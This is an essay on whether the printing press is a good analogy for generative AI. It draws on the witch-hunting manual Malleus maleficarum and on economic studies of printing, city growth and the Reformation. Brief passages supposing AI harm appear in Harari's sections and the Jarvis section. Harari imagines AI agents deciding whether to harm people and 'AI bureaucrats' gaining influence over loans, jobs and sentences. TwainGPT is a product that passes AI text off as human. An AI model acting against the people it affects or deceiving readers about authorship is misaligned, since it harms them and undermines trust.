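# The printing press as an analogy for how AI will reshape information

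## What the printing press changed and who compares AI to it

Around 1450, Johannes Gutenberg developed a printing press in Mainz that used movable metal type. Printers could arrange the small cast letters into a page, print as many copies as they liked, and then reuse the letters for the next page. Historians connect the press with the spread of literacy, the growth of modern science, and the Reformation, the break of Protestant churches from the Catholic Church that is dated from Martin Luther's protest of 1517. Since the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, writers have often compared the press with generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request. Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher made the comparison within months of ChatGPT's release.

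Both optimists and pessimists about AI compare it to the printing press. Optimists such as Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, argue that print made people better informed and that AI will do the same. Pessimists such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari reply that print also spread witch-hunting manuals and religious hatred, and they expect AI to spread falsehood even faster. Both sides cite real events, but they disagree mostly about which effects came from the press itself and which came from the people who used it.

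### Setting a page and selling a book

Printing predates Gutenberg. James Dewar's *The Information Age and the Printing Press* (1998) dates movable type made of baked clay to China in 1045 and metal type to Korea in the thirteenth century. But written Chinese needs thousands of characters, which made large-scale printing with movable type impractical, while European printers needed far fewer.

A compositor picked out the letters one at a time, added spaces to fill each line, and sorted everything back afterwards. The method barely changed for four centuries. Mark Twain learned it as an apprentice in Missouri. In *Mark Twain warned us about AI over a century ago*, the journalist Jeff Jarvis (2026) describes him pulling the handle of a wooden press up to 200 times an hour. Most of the labour went into preparing the page, and each extra copy then took a sheet of paper, some ink and a pull of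 the handle.

A scribe had to write out every copy of a book in full. In the mid-fifteenth century the Florentine banker Cosimo de' Medici contracted for 55 scribes, who produced 200 illuminated books in two years. *The Revolution Was Printed* (The American Interest, 2017) calls that rate amazing. It works out to between six and seven months of one scribe's time per book, close to the six months given in *We are an information revolution species* (2023) by Ada Palmer, a Renaissance historian at the University of Chicago. According to Dewar, an early printed edition ran to between 200 and 1,000 copies and took much less time to produce than a single manuscript. He also repeats the common estimate that by 1500 printers had made as many books as scribes had in the previous thousand years, but warns that hard statistics are scarce and that only the order of magnitude is reliable.

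Reliable figures for the fall in cost are harder to find. In a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird*, Palmer said that Gutenberg could make 300 copies of a book for the cost of one. That can't be literally true, because each copy needed its own paper, which was expensive. The expense of paper also caused Gutenberg's financial trouble, since he had to pay for the whole edition before he sold any of it.

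Palmer says Gutenberg printed 300 Bibles, sold seven in his small landlocked town, where the Church allowed few people to read one, and went bankrupt. The bank that seized his press also went bankrupt, as did his apprentices. She explains that 300 people in Europe wanted the book, but they were spread across the continent. Her explanation doesn't depend on the exact numbers, which seem more like a teaching example than a record from Mainz. *This is what Martin Luther tells us about today's technological disruption* (World Economic Forum, 2017) puts the edition at 180.

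Venetian printers could reach scattered buyers because travelers changed ships in Venice. A printer there could hand ten Bibles to each of thirty captains bound for thirty cities. Book fairs spread books by land. A printer arrived with a thousand copies of one title, traded with other printers, and went home with five copies each of two hundred titles. Palmer describes this network as developing after the press. The American Interest describes an older one, in which cheaper transport across the Alps and by sea supported trade fairs where manuscripts already sold well. On either account, printing was profitable only once printers could reach a scattered market, and Palmer dates the first real profits to the 1490s, forty years after the invention.

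Pamphlets followed in the 1510s. They were short and quick to print, and they carried news. The first edition of Luther's 1520 address to the German nobility ran to 4,000 copies and sold out within days, according to Church Times. Palmer regards the pamphlet as a revolution on the scale of the step from computers to mobile phones.

The evidence does not support the strong form of Palmer's favourite example of how fast print travelled. She wrote in 2023 that Luther's Ninety-Five Theses, his protest against the sale of indulgences (remissions of punishment for sin), were in print in London seventeen days after he released them in Wittenberg. Counting from 31 October 1517, that means 17 November. But Luther was still sending a copy to a friend in Erfurt on 11 November, according to *Sources for and against the Posting of the Ninety-Five Theses* (Leppin and Wengert, 2015), and the reprints it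 lists by the end of that year come from Nuremberg and Basel. *Henry VIII Burns Luther's Books, 12 May 1521* (Meyer, 1958) cites later evidence for England, a letter of 5 March 1518 with which the scholar Erasmus sent the theses to Thomas More, four months after their release. In the 2026 interview Palmer said only that a pamphlet could by then make the journey in seventeen days, which is plausible. Luther remembered the theses crossing all Germany in two weeks, though he was writing in 1541, in a polemic.

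### The internet as the new press

People were drawing lessons from Gutenberg for computers long before chatbots. Three of them made forecasts old enough to score.

Dewar, an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, argued in 1998 that print was the first true one-to-many medium and that networked computers were the first many-to-many medium. He expected changes as deep as those of the sixteenth century, mostly unintended and visible only after decades. That forecast would be hard to refute. His more specific forecasts did worse. He made a guess, which he called conservative, that 30% of American households would be connected by 2010, up from 11%, but well over half were. He also wrote that copyright would not work on networked computers, but copyright has survived.

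Dewar's main advice was to leave the internet unregulated, because countries that suppressed the press had fallen behind those that did not. The historical case for this is weaker than it looks, because Dewar himself attributes the Chinese result to the script and watery inks, and the Korean one to scholars who clung to Chinese characters when they had an alphabet. Neither explanation involves censorship. He also put the harms in an afterthought, though much of the later argument about the internet has been about the ones he listed in 1998: spam, viruses, organised harassment and people who post to start fights. He did call the paper "speculation of the highest order", and he had four weeks to write it.

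In *Newspapers and Thinking the Unthinkable* (March 2009), Clay Shirky, who taught at New York University, argued that presses had always been so expensive that few firms could compete. Advertisers therefore had little choice but to pay newspapers, and their money happened to pay for reporters. The internet removed the expense, which ended this arrangement. Shirky said nobody knew what would replace newspapers, since "We're collectively living through 1500", when people could see what was breaking but not what would follow. He recommended many small experiments, because nobody at the time had recognised how important it was that the Venetian printer Aldus Manutius made books smaller.

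The first half of this came true quickly. Dozens of American newspapers closed in 2009, as The Hindu noted a year later. Shirky was too sweeping about the remedies. He dismissed charging readers online as a false hope for most papers, including The New York Times, which went on to earn most of its revenue from subscriptions. The successful part of his argument, about advertising, depended little on Gutenberg. The comparison with 1500 adds a mood of uncertainty. The LSE's *Thinking the thinkable* (2009) made a similar complaint, asking how the history helps anyone decide what to do for journalism now. It also quoted the critic Adrian Monck, who objected that standardised printed texts had destroyed much medieval experiment, such as writing in margins.

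By 2017 the mood had changed. In *The False Prophecy of Hyperconnection*, an essay for Foreign Affairs, the historian Niall Ferguson contrasted the early hopes of Facebook and Twitter with the elections of 2016. He drew a parallel with Luther, who thought that if everybody could read the Bible they would form a priesthood of all believers. Ferguson told the property firm Knight Frank in 2018 that about 130 years of religious strife followed. He argued that people prefer others like themselves, and that a larger network makes it easier for them to cluster. History News Network's *Niall Ferguson's new book is a warning about the pernicious threat* quotes him predicting an age marked by "polarisation and, frankly, by conflict".

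American politics became more bitter after 2017, but it had been getting more bitter since before Facebook existed, so Ferguson's forecast may have come true for reasons other than the ones he gave. According to History News Network's summary, he argues that printing presses and the Web were both hard to control from the centre, whereas whoever held the hub of a telegraph or telephone system could dominate it. But his own essay blames a single company that held its users' data and ran the network they met on, which looks more like a telephone exchange than several hundred independent print shops.

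### An interval, or one long revolution

Another view treats the age of print as an exception in the history of information. Lars Ole Sauerberg coined the phrase "Gutenberg Parenthesis" for this idea, and Thomas Pettitt, his colleague at the University of Southern Denmark, developed it. In this view, people got most of their knowledge from fixed, finished texts for about five centuries. Before and after that period, knowledge spread more as it does in conversation, with people altering it as they passed it on.

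Jarvis used the phrase as the title of a book. In a 2023 interview for the World Economic Forum's *The Gutenberg Parenthesis*, he pointed out that people at first distrusted print because it was unclear who had made a statement, where and when. Anybody could print a pamphlet, so readers relied on people they knew. The essay, the modern novel and the newspaper arrived only around 1600. On controlling AI, Jarvis asked, "Well, why do you want to?" and said the danger lay in people rather than the technology.

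Jarvis's September 2026 essay is darker and turns from the press to a later invention, the typesetting machine. By the nineteenth century, steam presses could print thousands of pages an hour, but compositors still set type by hand, which limited output. Mark Twain invested about $200,000 in a typesetting machine that failed. The Linotype, which cast whole lines at once, succeeded and opened the way to mass newspapers. Twain's last, unfinished novel has ghostly "Duplicates" of printers who produce pages endlessly, and Jarvis asks whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are those Duplicates made real. He shares the scholar Matthew Kirschenbaum's worry that machine text could become so plentiful that people can no longer reliably communicate. The essay ends with TwainGPT, a product that rewrites AI text so that it passes for human.

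Jarvis leaves his question open, but the change from the press to the Linotype matters. The press made copying cheaper and the Linotype made typesetting cheaper, but people still had to write the words in both cases.

Palmer sees AI as part of the computer revolution, not as a revolution of its own. People in Silicon Valley ask her whether they are so special that they have had six Gutenberg revolutions in a row, ten years apart. She answers in *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (Liu, Palmer and Erkers, 2026) that there has been only one, the computer. Personal computers, the internet, mobile phones, social media and generative AI are successive uses of it, as pamphlets and newspapers were successive uses of the press. On this view, a chatbot is best compared to a pamphlet of the 1510s, a new product entering a network that others had already built, and the forty lean years after Gutenberg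 are no guide to how fast AI will spread.

In that conversation, she and the novelist Ken Liu also distrust the analogy's appeal. Palmer says technologists like to think they are speeding up history. Liu adds that people who present a change as historically inevitable no longer have to answer for it: "I'm just an agent of history." Palmer herself draws hope from the past. In 2023 she wrote that making expression more widely available "always aids the democratization of power", and that the dangers of AI lie in choices about copyright, safety nets and how to handle lost livelihoods. "Always" is a strong claim for a series of changes that includes the Reformation, whose wars she does not mention there.

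Palmer is right that AI belongs to the computer revolution if a revolution is defined by its machinery, since AI runs on computers. But a language model composes its own sentences, while pamphlets and newspapers carried sentences that people had written. Someone who defines a revolution by who or what composes the text will treat AI as a separate one.

### What an analogy has to name

*AI is (not) the new* (2026), by Google researchers Rida Qadri, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and Remi Denton, criticises "gestalt analogies", which convey that something big is happening without specifying which property the two technologies are supposed to share. Calling AI a new printing press could be a claim about the scale of distribution, the weakening of old authorities or speed, and each would call for a different policy. The paper asks anyone drawing a comparison to specify where in human practice the technology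 acts, on what principle it organises knowledge there, and by what mechanism. The setting matters because the same technology can have different effects in different areas. The telegraph led to the short factual dispatch in newspapers and to modern speculation in commodity markets.

They then distinguish structural consequences, which follow from how the technology works whatever people choose to do with it, from contingent ones, which depend on institutions and choices. Their structural example for print is the ability to make thousands of identical copies, which ended the gradual changes that hand-copying introduced into texts. Their contingent example is the split of the Catholic Church, which also required movements to translate the Bible and local princes willing to protect the reformers.

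An effect of print can be used to predict an effect of AI only if the feature of print that produced it is known and AI shares that feature. If the effect also depended on particular institutions, those must be present too.

The printing process itself only made copies identical, including their mistakes. Dewar quotes the anthropologist Renato Rosaldo's judgement that for roughly a century print did as much to perpetuate blatant errors as to spread truth. Accuracy came later, as readers formed the habit of sending corrections to publishers.

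The contingent example is open to dispute, and Qadri and colleagues concede that the line between the categories is contestable. They cite Elizabeth Eisenstein, whose *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) is the standard work on the effects of print, for the view that the press did not by itself break the Church. Dewar, drawing on a review of the same book, concludes nearly the opposite, that in an important sense print caused the Reformation. In Dewar's account, printed editions showed Luther the discrepancies between sacred texts, and the press let him publicise his conclusions before anyone could crush them, as the Church had crushed earlier heresies. The two readings could both be true if printing made such a revolt much more likely and princes decided whether it survived. Deciding between them requires evidence about which towns had presses and what happened there.

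## The witch-hunting manual: did print spread a deadly falsehood?

Town-by-town evidence of this kind exists for the European witch trials, which Harari uses as a warning about AI. The historian Brian Levack estimates that courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft between 1450 and 1750 and executed about 45,000 of them. The best-known guide to finding and trying witches, *Malleus maleficarum* ("The Hammer of Witches"), was printed in Speyer in 1487, within forty years of Gutenberg's invention. Large-scale witch-hunting was new, although belief in witches was far older. Harari thinks print helped cause the large hunts, and it probably did, though less than his account suggests.

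### Why more information need not bring more truth

In *Nexus* (2024), Harari argues against what he calls the naive view of information, that enough information leads to truth, and truth leads to both power and wisdom. People who hold this view admit that errors and lies occur but think the cure is more information. Harari finds the view in speeches by Ronald Reagan, in Google's mission statement, and in the work of the futurologist Ray Kurzweil, who cites the printing press as evidence that information technology sets off a "virtuous circle" of literacy, wealth, health and democracy.

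Harari grants that the view is sometimes right. Only about half of German children reached fifteen in the 1790s, and 99.5% do now, which would have been impossible without collecting and sharing huge amounts of medical data. But he denies that the view holds as a rule. In the Audible interview *With “Nexus,” Yuval Noah Harari gives AI the big-history treatment*, he said that an accurate account takes time and money to research, tends to be complicated and is often painful to hear, while a fiction can be cheap, simple and flattering.

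The usual reply is that truth wins in the long run because it gives people power. Nobody can build an atom bomb with false physics, for example. Harari answers that a bomb also requires miners, builders and farmers, and that so many people cooperate because they share a religion or ideology, which doesn't have to be true. So a society can be both powerful and deluded, as Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union were.

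Witch-hunting is his example from the age of print. *Information has no essential link to truth* (2025), one reader's notes on the book, quotes his conclusion that an unregulated information market "may well prioritize outrage over truth". On this account, print accelerated both the witch hunts and the scientific revolution but caused neither. Science prospered because bodies such as the Royal Society of London (founded in 1660) and the French Academy of Sciences (1666) earned trust by looking for errors, including their own.

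Harari calls an arrangement like this a self-correcting mechanism, which he defines in Big Think's *Yuval Noah Harari* as one that lets an entity identify and correct its own mistakes. Examples include elections, which let voters try one party and then change their minds, and the amendment procedure that let Americans write slavery out of their constitution. The Ten Commandments also take slavery for granted, but they have no amendment procedure. Science can correct itself even though scientists can be as stubborn as priests. The chemist Linus Pauling attacked the discoverer of quasicrystals, who later won a Nobel Prize for the discovery.

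He concludes from this that AI needs the same sort of institutions. He doesn't think anyone can foresee the dangers well enough to write all the rules in advance, so he wants well-staffed bodies that can spot mistakes and react as the technology develops. He would also ban AI systems from posing as people. In *Yuval Noah Harari*, he told Paul and Maitlis that governments should hold platforms liable for what their algorithms promote, but he was wary of letting companies censor what users post.

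### Kramer and the courts

Heinrich Kramer, who wrote the Malleus, was a Dominican friar and inquisitor whom critics had already accused of baseless persecution. In the autumn of 1484, a chaplain in Ravensburg, in southern Germany, called him in to investigate women blamed for strange weather and plague. The authorities convicted and executed two of them. The chaplain then obtained a recommendation from Rome and a better post in nearby Isny, where he promoted a hunt that killed dozens. So Kramer's methods could spread without a book, but only as far as his associates could take them.

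Some Church officials had obstructed Kramer, and he promoted the Malleus as a reproach to them. He took care to make it look authoritative. Early editions carried a papal bull calling for the suppression of witchcraft, an approval from the theology faculty at Cologne and an imperial decree against witches. The book named a Cologne professor, Jacob Sprenger, as co-author, though he probably wrote none of it.

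Kramer inherited the theory behind the hunts. Earlier in the century, theologians had begun to describe witches, previously seen as village sorceresses, as members of a conspiracy in league with the devil. Johannes Nider's *Formicarius*, first printed in 1475, treated witchcraft mainly as a moral problem that called for religious instruction. Kramer added a procedure. He urged secular judges as well as inquisitors to try witches and to relax the usual legal restraints. Manuals like his allowed torture, hearsay, evidence from dreams and indefinite detention.

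Nuremberg's city council consulted the book in 1489 when weighing charges against residents, and in the early 1580s the authorities in Trier cited it to justify their trials. Rulers later hired travelling specialists called *Hexenkommissare* (witch commissioners) to run whole campaigns.

Printers issued fourteen editions of the manual by 1520, none for the next half century, and another fifteen between 1574 and 1620. This timing complicates the link between printing and the hunts, because large hunts had resumed before the reprinting began, with one at Wiesensteig in 1562–63. Old copies could still have been in use, though, since more than 800 survive today.

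The *Malleus* is an awkward example of outrage beating truth in an open market. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Nexus*, Harari argues that printers earned more from lurid tales of witchcraft than from science. But Kramer wrote a long Latin treatise for princes and their law courts. A lack of gatekeepers doesn't explain its success either, because he could print the approval of a pope, an emperor and a university faculty at the front. Harari can account for this, because he thinks the Church had no way of admitting that its doctrine was wrong. But his example then supports a narrower conclusion, that gatekeepers who can't correct themselves may promote a falsehood, and is much weaker evidence of what happens when there are no gatekeepers.

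### Which cities began to hunt

Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao (2024) tested whether the printing of the Malleus made witch trials more likely. They studied 553 cities with at least 2,000 inhabitants in and around the Holy Roman Empire, a collection of mostly German states where local authorities could largely decide whether to hunt witches. They followed each city from 1400 until its first recorded trial, or until 1650 if it had none. About a quarter of the cities held at least one trial.

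The study used a catalogue of early printed books, which listed 28 editions of the Malleus from nine cities. For each year, it counted the editions printed in the previous ten years, first as a plain total and then with more weight on those printed nearby. It made similar counts of recent trials and of battles between Catholics and Protestants, and added data on trade routes, weather and city government.

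An average of 1.09 editions had appeared in the previous ten years. When that number was one standard deviation higher, at 2.82, the odds of a first trial were 29.7% higher. A quarter of the 553 cities, or about 140, held a first trial over 250 years, which gives each city an average chance of roughly 0.10% per year. The extra editions would raise that chance to about 0.13%, adding one first trial roughly every six years across all 553 cities.

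The researchers call the association "modest" but suspect they have underestimated it, because the catalogue records where and when printers issued an edition but not how many copies they made or where the copies went. Adding nine other witch-hunting manuals to the count didn't change the result. The researchers also tried shorter and longer periods and found no immediate effect, which they attribute to the time people needed to read the book and pass on its ideas.

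A more serious weakness is that the plain count of editions is the same for every city in a given year. The 29.7% therefore comes from comparing years, and anything else that rose and fell across the Empire in the same decades could have produced it, unless the researchers controlled for it. If the book was responsible, cities close to where it was printed might be expected to start first, but distance from the printing city made no difference. Doten-Snitker and colleagues reply that books travel and that their instructions are just as clear far away. That is reasonable, given how Palmer describes the trade at book fairs, but the case that the Malleus was responsible then depends on timing.

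Demand may also explain some of the timing, if printers reissued the Malleus because they saw interest in witches growing. The researchers counter that only five of the nine printing cities had any trials, and that three of those had none after 1489. But printers sold across the continent, so trials in their own towns are a poor measure of the demand they faced. The reprints after Wiesensteig look at least partly like a response to demand.

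The evidence for imitation is better, because exposure to nearby trials varied from city to city. Cities were more likely to begin trials when others nearby had recently held them. An increase of one standard deviation in a city's direct trade links was associated with 27.1% higher odds of a first trial. The same increase in links to well-connected cities was associated with a roughly twelvefold increase in the odds, though this estimate is unstable and changes a great deal when the other measures of trade links are left out. Unusual weather, which some historians have blamed for the hunts, made no difference.

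The economists Peter Leeson and Jacob Russ, who compiled the trial records used in this research, have an explanation that doesn't involve books. In a 2017 paper, *Witch Trials*, they argue that Catholic and Protestant churches competed for followers by prosecuting witches to advertise their power to protect people from the devil. In records covering more than 43,000 defendants in 21 countries, they found more trials where the competition was fiercer.

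Doten-Snitker and colleagues found only mixed support for the religious rivalry theory. First trials were more common after a decade with many battles between the two faiths, but less common close to the battles. As with the Malleus, the timing fits better than the geography. The two theories are compatible, because Leeson and Russ mainly try to explain how intense the persecution was, while Doten-Snitker and colleagues try to explain when a city first took it up. A manual could have helped introduce a practice that religious rivalry then made much deadlier.

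### Was Copernicus unread?

Harari contrasts the Malleus with *On the Revolutions of the Heavenly Spheres* (1543), in which Nicolaus Copernicus argued that the Earth goes round the Sun. He says Copernicus's book sold far fewer copies, and the number of editions supports him. It had three editions by 1617, while the Malleus had more than two dozen.

Copernicus's *De revolutionibus* sold poorly, but astronomers did read it. The writer Arthur Koestler had called it the book that nobody read, and the astronomer Owen Gingerich spent three decades tracking down copies to find out whether that was true. His census, published in 2002, lists about 600 surviving copies of the first two editions. Many have notes in the margins by working astronomers, some of whom copied notes from one another's books.

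More copies of the Malleus survive in total, but they come from about 28 editions, or around 30 copies per edition, compared with around 300 for Copernicus. Survival is a poor guide to sales, since owners take better care of an expensive astronomy book than of a working manual. Still, Copernicus evidently reached the few people in Europe who could follow his mathematics, and he didn't need a mass readership to change astronomy.

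The margin notes also raise a problem with Harari's dates. He told Maitlis that the establishment of scientific institutions "really led to the scientific revolution". But Kepler and Galileo both died before the Royal Society existed, and astronomers were checking and correcting Copernicus long before then. Harari could reply that an informal network of astronomers is a self-correcting mechanism too. In that case print was part of the mechanism, because astronomers in different cities could compare their results against the same page.

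### The press as a tool, AI as an agent

Harari makes a second claim about AI that is hard to reconcile with his use of the witch trials. "AI isn't a tool – it's an agent," he writes in *Nexus*, meaning that, unlike a bomb or a printing press, it can make decisions and come up with new ideas by itself. He compares the Facebook algorithm that promoted hatred of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar to a news editor rather than a press, because it selected what people saw.

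He has repeated the claim since. In a lecture at Keio University in Tokyo in May 2025, he classed the printing press with the atom bomb and the nuclear reactor as tools that people control, according to a summary by the blogger 飛虎行空 in *AI 與人類信任危機* (2026). At Davos in January 2026, he described AI as a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder, as The News reported in *When AI decides* (2026).

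If he is right, both the harms and the benefits of print are a poor guide to AI. Harari can't use the witch trials as a warning about AI and then dismiss Kurzweil's literacy and wealth because AI is a different kind of thing. His analogy still shows that making text cheap to copy does nothing to separate the true from the false. In Qadri and colleagues' terms, that is a structural consequence, whereas the deaths were contingent on what courts did.

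One objection to blaming the press is that courts and officials drove the hunts, since they arrested the suspects, tortured them and passed sentence. Doten-Snitker and colleagues found that self-governing cities had nearly six times the odds of a first trial. In the Hanseatic League, a trading alliance run by merchants, the odds were 82% lower than elsewhere, although its cities also lay farther from the presses that issued the Malleus and from the religious front lines. Harari accepts some of this, arguing that it took a bureaucracy as well as books to make witches seem real.

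The objection weakens Harari's case about print, but it makes his worry about AI agents easier to understand. The Malleus could have no effect until a judge acted on it. Harari fears a robot uprising less than "millions and millions of AI bureaucrats" with authority over loans, jobs and prison sentences. In an April 2026 article, which 林 describes in *哈拉瑞倫敦談AI* (2026), he argued that even AI with narrow abilities could gain influence through an organisation's payroll, contracts and records. A system used in this way would have the role of the judge rather than the book. The relevant history is then that of officials who applied a false theory through approved procedures, in which the press was only a secondary factor.

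Harari went further in London in October 2026. The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) took its headline from his remark that fascism isn't the worst case, because "Fascism is still human". But according to 林, he also said that the public still has time to choose between paths for AI, and he advised people to join communities of real people they trust. The witch trials are a reason for caution about that advice, because a local chaplain brought Kramer to Ravensburg, and cities seem to have picked up witch-hunting largely from their neighbours and trading partners.

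## The Reformation, city growth and science: did print pay off in the long run?

AI optimists can accept that print played some part in the witch trials, because they argue that its benefits were far larger. In *The Techno-Humanist Compass*, the introduction to his book *Superagency* (2025), Hoffman lists the printing press with the power loom, the telephone, the camera and the car as inventions that people feared at first and later relied on. He writes that books ended up "democratizing knowledge, accelerating human progress", and he expects the same from AI. He has invested in several AI companies, though he says he did so because he believes in the technology.

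Hoffman's list can't show how often such fears are justified, because he picked inventions that turned out well. Some of the early fears about print were correct. He mentions fifteenth-century critics who warned that the press would spread heresy and weaken the clergy, and within a century it had helped to do both. He concedes part of this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* (2025), a public interview. He said that modern science and medicine would be impossible without the press, but that nearly a century of religious war followed it. His biggest worry about AI is the transition.

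OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman made the comparison more cautiously to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. He said, "We think it can be a printing press moment," and added that people would have to work together to make it one (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). At the same hearing, Senator Josh Hawley asked whether AI would be like the printing press, which he credited with spreading liberty, or like the atom bomb.

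Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, uses the same history to argue for regulation. In Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024), he says that new technology produces upheaval long before stability. Since nobody can dictate how thousands of AI models behave, he wants governments to oversee their effects. His precedent is Pope Leo X's 1515 decree forbidding the publication of any book without the Church's approval. Wheeler calls the decree ham-handed, and it failed to keep Luther's theses out of print two years later.

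These arguments all assume that print brought large gains, an assumption economists have found surprisingly hard to confirm. Even if it is right, the gains may have depended on something that AI lacks, so AI might not bring similar ones.

### Did cities with presses do better?

The best-known evidence comes from the economist Jeremiah Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), which found that the populations of European cities with a press by 1500 grew 60% faster over the next century than those of otherwise similar cities. Dittmar used population because nobody has income figures for individual cities in 1500. Population is a reasonable substitute, since more people died in these cities than were born there, so a city could grow only by attracting migrants, who generally went where they could earn a living.

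Dittmar first compared 135 cities that had early presses with 319 that did not. On average, a printing city of 10,000 people in 1500 would have had about 13,100 by 1600, and a city without a press about 10,700. He reports this gap as 20 percentage points because he measures growth in logarithms, which makes it look slightly smaller. The gap stayed about the same when he allowed for ports, rivers, universities and other advantages, and the printing cities had not grown significantly faster before 1500.

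Printers might still have picked towns with good prospects that don't show up in the records. Dittmar addressed this by looking at how the trade spread. Casting good type required an alloy of lead, tin and antimony. Printers kept the right proportions secret, and the first known printed instructions appeared only in 1540. Almost all the early master printers were therefore Germans, and most had learned from Gutenberg's circle or its former apprentices. They moved outwards from Mainz, so a nearby town was more likely to get a press than an equally promising town far away. Dittmar treated distance from Mainz as if it were random. He estimated how much distance alone changed a city's likelihood of having a press, and used only that part of the difference in likelihood between cities to explain growth.

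This method gives a much larger advantage, 78 percentage points. The 60% in Dittmar's abstract seems to be the same estimate before conversion from logarithms, since his shorter summary also gives 60 for the Mainz method. Distance from Mainz did not predict growth in the century before 1500. When he tried distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg instead, he found no significant effect.

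The secrecy fits poorly with Wheeler's comparison of the press to open-source software. Of the 100 largest European cities, 40 had no printers in 1500, although Wheeler says every major city had them within fifty years.

Dittmar's larger estimate is very imprecise, with a reported standard error that implies a range from about 1 to about 215 percentage points. It also rests on the assumption that being near Mainz affected growth only through printing. If so, nearby towns should have grown faster once presses had spread. But Rubin (2012), who used the same method to study the Reformation in *Printing and Protestants*, found no link between distance from Mainz and growth in the sixteenth century. Rubin's sample leaves out Italy, Spain and England, which may explain the difference, although Dittmar finds the link among German-speaking cities alone.

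Most of the advantage was in ports. Among cities that were not seaports, early printing made no statistically significant difference, so much of the result rests on 16 ports with presses. Dittmar's sensible explanation is that print taught people how to do business, and merchants in ports had the most use for those skills. Between 1480 and 1550, printers issued hundreds of textbooks on commercial arithmetic, with exercises on interest, currency conversion and the division of profits. Luca Pacioli published the first printed description of double-entry bookkeeping in 1494.

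The benefits of printing could stay local only if books were expensive to move. Sending 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost about 30 days of a skilled craftsman's wages. Yet Doten-Snitker and colleagues relied on books travelling easily to explain why distance from the presses made no difference to witch trials. Both explanations could be right if a court could afford to import one Latin manual while apprentices needed cheap local copies.

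New Savanna's *Stop it! The printing press did not create the Enlightenment* (2023) argues that the press only spread ideas, and gives more credit to calculation with Arabic numerals, which reached Europe in the thirteenth century. But the printed textbooks Dittmar describes were one of the main ways people learned to calculate, so the arithmetic and the press probably both mattered.

None of this proves that Europe as a whole became richer. A city that grows by attracting migrants may slow its neighbours' growth. Dittmar attributes 18% to 68% of all city growth in the sixteenth century to printing, but this assumes that presses did not hold back cities without them. Economists who looked for an effect on productivity across whole economies had found none. One of them, Gregory Clark, called the effect "unmeasurably small", because books were such a small part of the economy. Dittmar points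 out that until the mid-1990s economists couldn't find an effect from computers in the productivity figures either. Another study did link book production to higher wages, but the wages were simulated.

### Competition among printers

Dittmar's first study counted a town as a printing town whether it had one printer or five. In *New media and competition* (2019), Dittmar and Seabold looked at how many firms competed and what they printed. According to Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism* (2019), they regard competition as the decisive part of the Gutenberg revolution. In an article for LSE, they report that book prices in a city fell by 25% when one more printing firm entered.

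Competition isn't random either, because printers would have moved to cities where business was improving. Dittmar and Seabold therefore looked at printers who died early, since the date of one man's death should have had little to do with a city's prospects. Dittmar (2013), in *New media, firms, ideas, and growth*, had found that a firm produced much less after its manager died, but that rivals expanded and new firms opened, so the city ended up with more competition and more books. Using these deaths, Dittmar and Seabold confirmed that competition affected what printers produced, and that cities with more business textbooks grew faster.

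Plague could confound the link between printing and city growth, since it killed printers and also changed the population directly. But it wouldn't easily explain why growth was linked particularly to merchants' manuals.

If Dittmar and Seabold are right, the printing press did more for a city with several printers than for a city with one. Much of the economic gain was what Qadri and colleagues call contingent, because it depended on people writing useful books and on nobody controlling the local market. Dittmar and Seabold suggest that this matters for today's concentrated technology industries.

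### Luther's pamphlets and the wars of religion

Between 1517 and 1520, Luther's 30 publications sold more than 300,000 copies. Reformers' pamphlets were typically about eight pages long, which made them cheap and easy to hide. Most people couldn't read, so the reformers wrote to be read aloud. Peddlers called out the titles of illustrated sheets that mocked the pope, and a literate bystander could explain the rest. Preachers then repeated the arguments in their sermons. There was no copyright, and a printer in Strasbourg would usually reprint a Wittenberg pamphlet rather than order copies from 500 kilometres away, so seizing one edition did little to prevent another.

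Jared Rubin tested whether towns with a press by 1500 were more likely to turn Protestant. He recorded each town's religion in 1530, 1560 and 1600 and, like Dittmar, treated distance from Mainz as a chance influence on whether a town got a press. In the published version, Rubin (2014) concludes that by 1600 the early printing towns were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant. The 2012 version puts the effect at 52 points in 1530 and 44 in 1560. Rubin expected the effect to shrink over time because other towns acquired presses, politics became more important and the Catholic Church fought back.

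These large numbers depend almost entirely on the Mainz method. In the raw data, printing towns were somewhat less likely to turn Protestant. Rubin then controlled for population, universities, bishops, trade, and distance from Wittenberg and from Zurich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a parallel movement. With those controls, printing towns were 9 points more likely to be Protestant in 1560 and 11 points more likely in 1600, but there was no clear effect in 1530, when it should have been strongest.

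Rubin's explanation for the jump to 52 points is that the Church was one of the first big customers for print, so presses clustered in cathedral and university towns that were slow to leave the Church. This is plausible, but the result relies heavily on one adjustment, and the effect in 1600 disappears under an alternative statistical model. Different evidence points the same way, though. In *Media, Markets and Institutional Change*, Dittmar and Seabold found that German-speaking towns with more competing printing firms in 1517 produced more Protestant texts.

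Print was certainly not enough by itself to make a place Protestant. Within modern borders, Italy had 56 of the 205 European cities with early presses and Germany had 40, but Italy stayed Catholic. Rubin's main estimates leave out Italy and Spain because religion didn't vary between their towns, so the estimates describe places where politics allowed either outcome. *The reformation and the book* warns that the close partnership between print and Protestantism in Germany may not have existed elsewhere, and in France things went very differently.

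Where the Reformation succeeded, people already resented the sale of indulgences and the clergy's privileges, and someone in power was willing to act. Of the 65 imperial cities, 50 accepted the Reformation at least for a time, often because the city council brought in sympathetic preachers. Rulers also stood to gain, since secular authorities acquired enormous wealth from the monasteries that closed (Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman, *Religious Competition and Reallocation*, 2018).

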